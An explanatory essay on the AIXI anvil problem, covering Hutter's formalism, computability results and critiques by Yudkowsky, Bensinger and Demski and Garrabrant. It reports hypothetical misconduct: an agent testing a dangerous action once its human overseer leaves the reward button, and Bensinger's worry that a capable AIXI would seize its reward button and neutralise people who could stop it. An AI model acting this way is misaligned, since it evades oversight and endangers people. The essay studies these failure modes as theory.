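# The AIXI anvil problem: can a non-computable agent be part of the computable world it acts in?

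## What is AIXI, and why does it stand outside its world?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to define the best way to behave for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings but can compute without limit. Nobody can run AIXI. It is a formula, closer to the definition of a perfect chess move than to a chess engine, and researchers use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

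The AIXI anvil problem is an objection to this definition. AIXI considers only computable worlds, but it is not itself computable, so none of those worlds contains it. Critics conclude that AIXI could never understand that something in the world might destroy it, and that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Whether these conclusions follow depends on the details of the formula.

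### The loop of actions and percepts

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from an agent and an environment that take turns. At each step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. An observation can be as small as one bit or as large as a camera image. The agent and the environment exchange only actions and percepts.

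The history is the record of everything so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the action just taken. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) makes stronger assumptions, for instance that the world has a manageable number of states to which the agent keeps returning. Hutter makes no such assumptions, so an action at step 1 may affect what happens at step 1,000, and the agent may never see the same situation twice.

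The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards up to some last step $m$, its lifetime. (Some versions have an infinite lifetime and count later rewards for less.) It considers the whole sum because the next reward alone may not show which action is best. In chess with a reward only for winning, for example, an agent that looks one move ahead has no basis for choosing a move until the very end of the game.

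Hutter also models the loop as two Turing machines, one for the agent and one for the environment. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes the agent's percepts on another. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter specifies that the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". The setup is symmetric except that only the agent has a reward to maximise.

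### Solomonoff's weighting of programs

If the agent knew its environment, it could calculate the best policy, however long that took. But it doesn't, so Hutter borrowed from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s had worked out an ideal method for the simpler problem of predicting the rest of a sequence of symbols from its beginning.

Solomonoff's idea was to consider every program that could be printing the sequence, and to give short programs more weight. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips happen to spell out one particular program $p$, which is $\ell(p)$ bits long, is $2^{-\ell(p)}$. So the chance that the machine's output begins with the string $x$ is

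$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. This is the universal prior for sequences.

Program length also makes "simple" precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a universal machine $U$, $K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program prints it, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the results themselves. Switching to a different universal machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

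A predictor that uses $M$ can learn to predict any sequence that a program generates, without knowing in advance what kind of sequence to expect. Its error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that actually comes next. Hutter shows that the squares of these errors, summed over an infinite run, total at most $\tfrac12 \ln 2$ times the complexity of the sequence. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 35. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictor becomes nearly certain of each next symbol.

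There is one oddity in $M$. Some programs print a few symbols and then halt, or run on for ever without printing another. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards any continuation of $x$, so the continuations can add up to less than $x$ itself. The mathematical term for such an assignment is a semimeasure. Exactly: a function $\nu$ from finite strings to numbers between 0 and 1 is a semimeasure if

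$$\nu(\epsilon)\le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(x)\ \ge\ \sum_{s}\nu(xs)\ \text{ for every string } x,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty string and $s$ runs over the possible next symbols. With equality everywhere it is an ordinary probability measure. Say $\nu(x)=0.5$ and the only continuations, $x0$ and $x1$, have 0.3 and 0.1. Then 0.1 is missing, a fifth of what $x$ had. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the usual interpretation, that the missing part is the probability that the sequence ends after $x$. (Some researchers go on to read it as the agent's death, which becomes important once anvils are involved.)

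### Three grades of computability

What follows needs finer distinctions than "computable" and "not computable". A function $f$ that assigns a number to each string is computable if a program can calculate $f(x)$ to any requested accuracy. Two weaker grades of computability concern programs that only make a series of guesses at $f(x)$. Let $\phi(x,n)$ be the $n$-th guess, and suppose that a program can compute every guess.

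- $f$ is lower semicomputable if the guesses never go down, $\phi(x,n)\le\phi(x,n+1)$, and tend to $f(x)$ as $n$ grows.
- $f$ is limit-computable if the guesses tend to $f(x)$, with no condition on how they get there.

The halting problem is the classic illustration. Let $f(p)$ be 1 if program $p$ eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. We can approximate $f(p)$ by starting with a guess of 0, running $p$ step by step, and changing the guess to 1 if $p$ halts. The guess never decreases and eventually settles on the correct value, so $f$ is lower semicomputable. But Turing proved that no program computes $f$, and this procedure doesn't compute it because we can't tell whether a guess of 0 is final or will later change. If we swap the values, so that 1 means "runs forever", the guess starts at 1 and may drop to 0. The resulting function is still limit-computable, but it is no longer lower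 semicomputable.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare limit-computation to an anytime algorithm. One can stop the program at any time and take its current answer, which will be nearly right if the program has run long enough, but nobody can tell how long that is. For problems that are not limit-computable, an ordinary computer cannot even approach the right answer in the limit.

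Solomonoff's $M$ is lower semicomputable. If we run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a total once its output begins with $x$, the total only grows. But prediction needs a ratio, the weight of $x$ followed by $s$ divided by the weight of $x$. While both weights are still growing, the ratio may rise or fall, and Leike and Hutter list these conditional probabilities as limit-computable and nothing stronger.

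### The mixture over environments

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent needs hypotheses about a world that responds to what it does. Hutter therefore replaced programs that print a sequence with programs that read actions and write percepts. The notation is

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_t$ if the agent's actions are $a_1,\ldots,a_t$. AIXI's hypothesis class, the set $\mathcal M$ of worlds to which it gives some probability, contains every such $\nu$ that meets two conditions. It has to be a lower semicomputable semimeasure over percepts, and it has to be chronological, which means that a percept may depend on past actions but not on future ones. The universal prior over environments is the weighted sum of them all:

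$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also allow other weights, as long as they are positive, lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1. They give a second form of the prior, equal to the first up to a constant factor, which sums $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over all programs $q$ that turn the actions so far into the percepts so far. These programs are deterministic, but they can still represent worlds with chance, because a noisy world amounts to a probability distribution over many deterministic ones.

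In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) traces the construction to two old maxims. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the facts, which is why the class $\mathcal M$ is enormous. Ockham preferred the simplest hypothesis, so simpler ones get more weight.

The agent learns by Bayes' rule. After action $a_t$ and percept $e_t$, the new weight of each environment is its old weight times a correction:

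$$w_\nu^{\text{new}} = w_\nu^{\text{old}}\cdot\frac{\nu(e_t \mid \text{history},\,a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid \text{history},\,a_t)}.$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If the true environment has non-zero weight in the mixture, then with probability one the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues trace this theorem to Blackwell and Dubins. The theorem's condition is called a grain of truth, and the central question in the anvil debate is whether AIXI would satisfy it if it were part of a real world.

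Even with a grain of truth, the theorem covers only the percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes, so an agent that never presses a certain button may stay wrong about it forever. Hutter concedes a related point, that no universal agent can match, in every environment, the average reward of an agent that knew the environment from the start. He proves the weaker result that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and strictly better in at least one.

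### How AIXI chooses

Prediction and planning now come together in a single rule. At step $t$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\ \max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\ (r_t+\cdots+r_m)\ \xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

It is easiest to read from the right. The last factor, $\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$, is the probability that the mixture gives to a complete life: the actual history up to now, followed by one imagined future up to the last step $m$. In front of it stands the total reward that this future would bring. Each $\sum_{e}$ adds up over the percepts that might arrive at that step, which, with the probabilities as weights, amounts to taking an average. Each $\max_{a}$ picks the best action at that step, given everything that has happened in the imagined future by then. And $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action itself where $\max$ would return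 its value. (Strictly, one should divide by the probability of the history so far. That number is the same for every action, so leaving it out never changes the winner.)

The agent averages over its percepts because it can't choose them, and maximises over its actions because it can. Since the maximum over $a_{t+1}$ is to the right of the sum over $e_t$, the later action can depend on the earlier percept, so AIXI plans for what it will have learned by then. This also means it needs no separate instruction to explore. If an experiment is likely to improve later choices by enough, the sum already includes its value.

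### An example with two environments

A small case shows the machinery at work. Let there be only two environments. Environment A has a 3-bit description and B a 5-bit one, so their raw weights are $2^{-3}=1/8$ and $2^{-5}=1/32$. Dividing both by their sum, $5/32$, gives 0.8 and 0.2. (The real class is infinite and real descriptions are longer.)

The agent lives for three steps and goes left or right at each one. Environment A gives one unit of reward for every "left", and environment B gives one unit for every "right". Both give the reward only in the last percept, so the agent can't tell from earlier rewards which environment is real. Every percept also shows whether a lamp is lit. The lamp lights with probability 1/4 in A and always lights in B, and the agent's actions don't affect it.

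For the first choice, "left" adds $0.8\times1+0.2\times0=0.8$ to the expected total and "right" adds 0.2. The lamp will be equally informative either way, so AIXI has nothing to gain by experimenting and goes left.

Then the lamp lights. The mixture had given this a probability of $0.8\times\tfrac14+0.2\times1=0.4$. The new weight of A is $0.8\times\tfrac14/0.4=0.5$, and the new weight of B is $0.2\times1/0.4=0.5$. After one observation, the simpler hypothesis is no longer favored, and the two actions are exactly tied. AIXI's definition doesn't specify how to break ties, so it may choose either action. (Leike and Hutter point out that breaking a tie is trivial but detecting one can be very hard, which is one source of AIXI's incomputability.) If the lamp lights a second time, the same arithmetic gives A 0.2 and B 0.8, and AIXI goes right. If the lamp had stayed dark even once, B's weight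 would have fallen to zero, because B gives a dark lamp probability zero.

Alternating maximum and average lets AIXI choose each action after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Its expected total is 2.55, compared with 2.4 for an agent that had to fix all three actions in advance and could do no better than left, left, left. The difference comes entirely from the case in which the lamp lights twice, which has probability 0.25. In that case, switching to "right" for the last action raises the expected reward from that action from 0.2 to 0.8.

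These calculations never included the probability that the agent would go left. Going left was an action the agent took, and it did not affect the weights of A and B, which changed only in response to the lamp.

### Where the formula puts the agent

That omission is the first point where the mathematics separates AIXI from the world. In $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, the actions are to the right of the bar, as inputs. An environment fully specifies how percepts follow from actions, but not where the actions come from. Leike and Hutter explicitly state that an environment in this sense is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. $\mathcal M$ therefore cannot include a hypothesis like "this world contains a machine that will go left at noon, and I am that machine", at least not as a statement about the agent's own next action.

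The second place is the row of maxima in the choice rule. Whatever has happened in an imagined future by step $t+5$, the formula still takes $\max_{a_{t+5}}$ over every action, so the agent is certain to choose the best one. An environment can ignore all further actions and give no reward for the rest of time, but it cannot change the rule that produces the actions, because that rule is part of the formula and not of any world the formula ranges over. The same is true in Hutter's mechanical picture, where the agent's memory is on private work tapes that the environment cannot write to.

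Wyeth and Hutter call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who held that mind and body are two separate substances. A Cartesian agent is one whose theory treats its decision process as outside the world and connected to it only by actions and percepts. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this with a man playing a video game, who sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may be unsure which game it is, and may hold every possible game in his head, but he never has to wonder what the game will do to his brain. They contrast him with an embedded agent, whose decision process is part of the world it reasons about, so the world can change it.

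Demski and Garrabrant find AIXI's dualism throughout the best current theories of rational agency, and Meulemans and colleagues, who call such agents "decoupled", find it in the standard theory of reinforcement learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still describes AIXI's environment as a Turing machine that receives the agent's actions on an input tape.

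Two separate obstacles keep AIXI out of its worlds. The first is the Cartesian form of the theory, which does not depend on computability, since a computable program can also be a Cartesian agent. Some environment in that program's hypothesis class might even contain an exact copy of its code, but the choice rule would not connect what happens to the copy with the agent's expectation that it will keep choosing the maximizing actions. The second obstacle is that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in $\mathcal M$, so none of them can contain a copy of it. A repair that makes the agent computable leaves the first obstacle in place, and a repair that lets the world's laws govern the agent's actions still has to deal with the second.

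## What does the anvil argument claim, and where does it come from?

The best-known version of the objection is a 2008 blog comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and the dangers of advanced AI. In 2003, he had made a related criticism of AIXI, without the anvil, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He claimed that people can easily solve certain physical problems that AIXI can't solve even in principle. AIXI made a good test case because it is completely defined, so nobody could answer a criticism by promising to add a feature later, as the builder of an unfinished system can.

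His example came from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gets you more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both choose the same thing, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, and you should cooperate. In a mailing-list post titled *Re: Status of Superrationality*, Yudkowsky (2003) used the name "Golden Law" for the underlying principle that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes give identical or correlated outputs, wherever they run.

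To use this principle, an agent has to recognise that something in the world is running the same decision process as itself. AIXI can't represent this, because it treats its own action as a free input and the copy as part of the environment that produces its percepts. It can consider the hypothesis that the other player's move always matches its own, since that rule is computable, and it might learn this from repeated play. But it can't work out the match in advance from the fact that the two machines are alike.

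### From the copy to the anvil

Fox's wiki entry *Anvil Problem* traces the anvil to a comment Yudkowsky posted on 15 March 2008. Another commenter had suggested that with enough computing time we could build a working AI from AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Yudkowsky answered that sooner or later AIXI and AIXItl would both "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He argued that neither can conceive that an event in the outside universe might change how it computes. He wrote that, for the same reason, AIXI could not comprehend drugs, let alone suicide. He added that anyone with the computing power to run AIXItl could also run other programs of similar size, which AIXItl couldn't model.

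The phrase "just to see what happens" refers to how AIXI explores. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable rule, including one under which a crushed head brings a large reward. An agent that assumes it will still be choosing actions afterwards may regard the anvil as a low-risk way to test that rule.

Yudkowsky's comment is wrong, as stated, that the mathematics of AIXI assumes you always get a chance to win back what you lose. Hutter's definition makes no such assumption, and AIXI accounts for permanent losses when it plans. Some theorems about long-run performance do require environments in which agents can recover from mistakes. Where mistakes are permanent, AIXI loses those guarantees but is still well defined.

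A more exact version appeared in 2012 in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model*, a book chapter by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. They credit it to Daniel Dewey, who made the point to them privately in August 2011. Dewey's point concerns the row of maxima in AIXI's choice rule. AIXI's definition assumes that it will keep choosing the best action until its horizon, even in an imagined future where something has predictably destroyed the machine that does the choosing. AIXI doesn't predict its future actions by modelling itself.

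Suppose a robot runs some approximation of AIXI and receives 6 units of reward a day at a workbench. Its casing has a lever that only a falling anvil can move, and the lever unlocks a button that gives 10 units for each day the robot presses it. The formula assumes the robot will take the best action on every later day, so it calculates a reward of 10 a day for dropping the anvil and pressing the button, compared with 6 for staying at the bench. The robot therefore drops the anvil, which crushes its computer. Nothing presses the button, and the true return is 0. The robot may have been right about the lever and the button, but it wrongly assumed that it would still exist to press it.

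### Bensinger's case against AIXI

Rob Bensinger developed these remarks into a full argument in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who makes a fair number of good points. His earlier essay, *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, had named three symptoms of AIXI's separation from the world: it can't believe that it will die, it cares only about its own inputs, and it doesn't improve itself. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he considers whether a patch could fix them.

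Bensinger does not object to AIXI's incomputability. He thinks that Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of forming beliefs, is the wrong foundation even for agents we could build, and the core of his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any agent we build will be a physical object inside the world it is learning about, so that world can damage it or upgrade it.
2. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs that take in its actions and put out its percepts. How it gets from percepts to its next action is fixed by the choice rule, and no hypothesis covers it.
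3. So no evidence can lead AIXI to expect that an event in the world will change how it chooses.
4. An agent that can't expect this will handle damage, death and upgrades badly.

Xia first tries to supply the missing knowledge. She proposes building AIXItl and pointing a scanner at its transistors, so that it receives a 0 or a 1 for the state of each one. She expects it to soon have an excellent model of its hardware. Bensinger accepts that it would predict the scanner's readings very well, but replies that the readings are just more percepts. Under the equation, AIXItl still chooses every future action by updating on intact memories. However much it learns about the cells that store those memories, it won't conclude that a smashed cell means a different choice. This reply seems right to me as a reading of the formula, and it supports step 3, though step 4 is much more open to dispute.

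Her next idea is to train the agent to fear these dangers. Hutter has suggested that a human could watch the agent and control its reward with a button, so the human could lower the reward a little each time the agent reaches for the anvil or walks towards a cliff. Bensinger raises three objections. The agent learns only what its trainers think is deadly, which won't help with a danger they never thought of. Small punishments don't teach it to fear getting zero reward forever, so if it suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, it may still find the jump worth trying. It will also notice that punishments come only when a human is near the button, so a good Bayesian would test the cliff edge once the human had left.

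### Can AIXI believe in its own death?

Xia also proposes changing the hypotheses. One could delete every program that keeps giving rewards after a sign of imminent death, but someone would first have to list every pattern of pixels that a camera might record just before the agent's death. She suggests starting the agent in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger replies that this false belief would either distort the agent's other beliefs about the world or be abandoned once the agent tested it.

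Her best proposal is a special DEATH symbol that only more DEATH can follow, or, more simply, programs that halt. Bensinger replies that for any program that reproduces the agent's history so far and then halts when the anvil lands, another program reproduces the same history and continues the pattern. He argues that the second program will be shorter because it doesn't need a special rule for an event the agent has never seen. If that rule adds 20 bits, the halting program starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Both programs match the agent's history equally well, so no evidence before the anvil falls can change that ratio.

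Xia objects that Solomonoff induction can predict endings. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of its leading guesses would be 2 followed by zeros forever. Bensinger replies that a life doesn't count down like that. An agent at the edge of a cliff has a long and complicated history in which every period of darkness and every punishment eventually stopped. He compares the agent to someone who has had a morning of freak accidents with a toaster. That person would expect another burn but wouldn't conclude that making toast will end the universe.

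This is a weaker charge than the one he started with. If halting programs are in the class, AIXI can represent the end of its percepts but gives it a low probability, and the semimeasures in Hutter's mixture already leave some probability for sequences that end. The simplicity argument also has a gap. A commenter on Bensinger's essay, Cyan, asked why the mistaken picture should have the shorter program. The shortest explanation of years of camera images might be a program that simulates the room and reads the signal off the camera's cable. In that program, the signal goes dead when the simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera, without any special rule. The program would need extra bits to predict that the images continue.

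Bensinger conceded in the comments that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one. He had also argued that a better design must be possible, since humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan replied that his children would have done that sort of thing if their parents hadn't been watching.

### Inputs and upgrades

The charge that AIXI cares only about its inputs is true of the formula, which maximises only the sum $r_t+\cdots+r_m$. Bensinger expects a capable AIXI to conclude that the surest way to get a high reward is to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it. This is a serious worry about reward maximisers, but it has little to do with the anvil problem. An agent that cares only about reward has reason to protect its body if it expects the reward to stop without it. An agent that cares about the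 outside world could still be mistaken about how an anvil would affect its choices.

AIXI's failure to improve itself is closer to the anvil problem. Its formula assumes that AIXI will take the best possible action at every future step, so an upgrade that would improve its future choices adds nothing to its expected reward. A robot that reasons this way sees no harm in damage to its decision process and no benefit in repairing it.

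Bensinger would replace AIXI with an agent that looks for the simplest lawful world in which something like itself would arise, together with uncertain "bridge hypotheses" about which physical states correspond to which of its experiences. He admits that this proposal is informal and might have worse flaws than AIXI.

### Three claims that need different premises

People who cite the anvil problem often run three claims together:

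- The existence claim is that AIXI cannot run in any computable world.
- The representation claim is that AIXI gives no probability to any world that computes AIXI.
- The behaviour claim is that AIXI, or an approximation of it, would therefore damage or destroy itself.

The existence claim needs two premises, that AIXI is incomputable and that the world is computable. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, prove a strong form of the first: AIXI is not even limit-computable, although limit-computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its performance. Neither premise concerns AIXI's beliefs or rewards.

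The representation claim depends on AIXI's hypothesis class, not on whether the real world is computable. If physics turned out to permit machines that solve the halting problem and more, someone might build AIXI, and the existence claim would no longer apply to our world. But that AIXI would still consider only the environments in Hutter's class, none of which contains it.

A large enough computable world can contain AIXItl, but AIXItl's own hypotheses cannot include a complete model of it. It considers programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ steps, so trying them all takes roughly $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. With a limit of 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ times as long as any one program may run.

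If the existence claim is right and AIXI can't exist in a computable world, then an anvil in that world can't destroy it. One could imagine AIXI outside the world, controlling a robot remotely, but then its dualism would be correct. The anvil would destroy the robot, AIXI would go on computing, and the hypothesis that the screen stays blank and its actions have no effect from then on would describe an ordinary computable environment. So the behaviour claim has to be about approximations of AIXI, and it needs the extra premise that they inherit the flaw.

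It also needs premises about weights and rewards. Go back to the robot with the lever on its casing. It can't represent the truth, which is that the anvil will stop it from choosing. But it can represent a substitute: after the anvil, no action has any effect and every reward is zero. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the hypothesis that the button will work as hoped, and let the substitute have the remaining $1-p$. The anvil is then worth

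$$10p + 0\cdot(1-p) = 10p$$

a day, against 6 at the bench. The robot drops the anvil if $p$ is above 0.6 and leaves it alone if $p$ is below 0.6. Its picture of what the anvil does to it is wrong in both cases. Nothing in the existence or representation claim fixes the value of $p$, which depends on the prior and on everything the robot has seen.

A commenter on Bensinger's essay, itaibn0, offered a case where experience would push $p$ down. An AIXI agent runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. If it loses one machine, it can discover that it no longer sees or acts in that place. It is hard to see why it would then be careless about losing all of them.

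The critics also disagree about what the flaw would make an agent do. Yudkowsky predicted that it would drop the anvil as an experiment. In early versions of Fox's entry, the agent instead doesn't care about an anvil that is already about to fall. *AIXI and Existential Despair* puts an approximation of AIXI in an indestructible box and predicts that it will learn a physical model of the world, including the box. If physics already determines what comes out of the box, the model doesn't need the agent's choices to explain the output, so the agent comes to doubt that its choices affect anything and starts to behave erratically.

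An accurate self-model wouldn't settle whether an agent would destroy itself either. An agent that knows exactly what an anvil would do to it will still drop one on itself if the reward is large enough and arrives early enough. The representation claim gives a reason to distrust AIXI's judgement about its own destruction, and no theorem guarantees that AIXI would protect itself. But to show that AIXI would destroy itself, a critic has to specify the approximation, prior and history.

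### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant treat AIXI's problem as part of a broader one. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Alexei's controller and screen define his actions and observations, he can hold the whole game in his head, and he can treat himself as a fixed, indivisible thing. Emmy has none of these advantages. Her choices are events in the same world as their effects, and her head is much smaller than that world. She is also made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, and she or an accident can rearrange her own parts.

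They derive four problem areas from Emmy's situation. The first is decision theory, which covers how she should compare actions when her own choice is one of the facts about the world. The second is embedded world-models, or how she can form useful beliefs about a world that is larger than she is and includes her. The third is robust delegation, or how she can ensure that a successor, including her later and perhaps cleverer self, will pursue what she wants. The fourth is subsystem alignment, or how she can keep her own parts from working against one another.

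The anvil case belongs mainly to embedded world-models, because AIXI lacks a hypothesis in which the world contains the agent and can alter it. It also raises the decision-theory problem, since AIXI evaluates the anvil by assuming optimal later choices that the anvil would prevent. It slightly involves robust delegation too, because AIXI relies on its later self to carry out the plan without accounting for whether that self will exist or still choose the same way. Subsystem alignment doesn't come up, because AIXI's decision process is a single formula with no parts that could pursue goals of their own.

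## Why can no computable world contain AIXI, and does an approximation escape?

For any program that predicts a sequence of bits by giving a probability to 0 and a probability to 1 at each step, we can write a second program that runs the first and prints the less likely bit. The second program is a computable world in which the predictor does terribly, because it always gives the bit that comes next a probability of at most one half.

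This is a diagonal argument, of the kind Turing used for the halting problem. It works against every computable predictor, and improving the predictor doesn't help, since the improved version has a bad world of its own. So no computable predictor succeeds in all computable worlds. (Strictly, a program can't always tell whether a computable number is exactly one half. But the second program can calculate both probabilities to within 0.01 and print the bit that looks less likely. The true probability of that bit is then at most 0.51, which is still bad enough.)

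Solomonoff's universal prior $M$ does succeed in all computable worlds, so no program can compute it. Leike and Hutter derive the contradiction in one line. $M$ gives every computable sequence some fixed weight $w$, and the probability of the sequence's first $t$ bits never falls below $w$, however large $t$ is. If $M$ were computable, the sequence $z$ that a program prints against it would be computable too, so it would have such a weight. But each new bit of $z$ at least halves the probability, which gives

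$$2^{-t}\ \ge\ M(z_{1:t})\ \ge\ w\ >\ 0 \quad\text{for every } t.$$

If $w$ were $2^{-200}$, this would already be false at bit 201.

### From predictors to agents

AIXI acts as well as predicts, so a world designed to defeat it has to respond to its actions. Suppose some program computes AIXI's action for every history. Leike and Hutter construct a world with two parts, purgatory and heaven. In purgatory, the world runs the program at each step and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program outputs. The first time the agent does anything else, it moves to heaven and gets a reward of 1 at every later step. This world is computable because the program is.

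AIXI always does what its own program outputs, so it stays in purgatory. The purgatory world is in its hypothesis class, say with a weight of 1/1000 on a scale where heaven is worth 1. AIXI's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the true value, 0, so at some point it drops below 1/1000. But the purgatory world predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least 1/1000, and deviating would lead to heaven if that world is real. Deviating is therefore worth at least 1/1000, which is more than AIXI expects from carrying on. AIXI takes the best action, so it deviates, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions. The proof works for every choice of universal machine.

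No computable world can contain AIXI. If one contained a machine that gives AIXI's action for every history, we could simulate the world, feed a history to the simulated machine and read off the action. The simulation would then be a program for AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI is not computable.

A computable world can't contain a machine that matches AIXI over an unlimited future, but it could contain one that acts exactly as AIXI would for 100 steps. With a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, only finitely many histories are possible, so a finite table can list the right action for each. Leike and Hutter note that this makes the policy for any single lifetime computable. With two actions and two percepts, the table for 100 steps would have more than $10^{59}$ entries, and the theorem gives no way to fill them in.

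### Why no hypothesis contains AIXI

The representation claim takes one more step, because AIXI's class includes lower semicomputable worlds as well as computable ones. Suppose the agent plays a board game against a second AIXI, whose moves are the agent's percepts. A correct hypothesis would predict every move with certainty, however the agent played, and would always assign zero probability to the game stopping.

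If a hypothesis like that is lower semicomputable, it is also computable. We can approximate the probabilities of all sequences of $n$ percepts at once, using estimates that only go up. The true probabilities add up to 1, so once the estimates add up to 0.99, none of them can be more than 0.01 too low. We therefore know how accurate the estimates are, which is what computability requires. The hypothesis would then be a program for AIXI's moves, and no such program exists.

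Genewein and colleagues give the same reason in 2026 for why AIXI can't consider itself as embedded in the world, and they add that it can't consider other AIXI agents there either. (They credit Meulemans and colleagues with a theory that addresses both problems.)

The representation claim doesn't cover worlds that AIXI affects only through its actions. Each hypothesis receives those actions as inputs, so it doesn't need to compute AIXI to predict the percepts. If we connected AIXI to a chess server, the environment would be the server, which is computable, and AIXI could learn it perfectly. The problem arises when AIXI's calculations affect its percepts by some other route, such as a thermometer on its processor, a camera pointed at its memory, or a rival with the same design. Then the class may contain no hypothesis that is exactly right, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

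### How far above its worlds is AIXI?

Logicians grade incomputable functions by how much extra help a machine would need to compute them. The usual unit of help is an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers a fixed kind of question. A halting oracle answers whether any given ordinary program halts. With one, a machine can compute every limit-computable function. Leike and Hutter's results, with a few standard facts, give this ladder:

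| Object | Grade |
|---|---|
| An environment that never ends | computable |
| Any environment in AIXI's class | lower semicomputable |
| The universal prior over environments | lower semicomputable |
| The best expected reward after a given action | limit-computable |
| An agent that comes within a fixed margin of AIXI's expected reward | limit-computable, and for some universal machines not computable |
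| AIXI itself | not computable, and at most limit-computable with a halting oracle |

Ties cause the last step up. Suppose "left" and "right" are both worth exactly 0.5. A program that approximates the values might estimate left at 0.501 and right at 0.499, then 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. Both estimates converge, but the action that looks better may keep changing forever. An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid this by keeping its current choice until another action looks better by some margin, say 0.01. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the choice stops changing. Leike and Hutter show that the margin can shrink towards zero over the agent's life.

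Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable, but their theorems are more qualified. They prove this for some versions of AIXI under Hutter's original definition, which ignores rewards in any future that ends. Under the definition they prefer, which counts every reward, they prove a result this strong only for an agent that is optimal for one specially built environment. They show that AIXI itself is never computable but can be computed in the limit with a halting oracle.

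Settling for near-optimal actions doesn't make the agent computable either. Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment that offers a choice between two doors. The agent sees a number $n$. The first door gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever. The second gives a reward of 1 at every step forever if program $n$ halts, and otherwise the world ends. This world is lower semicomputable, since it can run program $n$ and give the reward once the program halts. If we choose a universal machine that gives this world half of the weight, the better door's expected reward is at least 1/8 higher than the other's for every $n$. An agent that always comes within 1/9 of the best expected reward must therefore choose the better door every time. Its choices would then show which programs halt, so the agent can't be computable.

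### Why an ordinary oracle doesn't close the gap

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why giving the worlds more computational power does not let them contain AIXI. It starts with why a universal prior is harder to compute than the worlds it covers. No program can list exactly the computable probability distributions for the prior to cover, because some candidates run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can weed them out. Solomonoff included these candidates as semimeasures, which makes a complete list possible. However, the mixture over that list is only lower semicomputable, and its predictions are only limit-computable.

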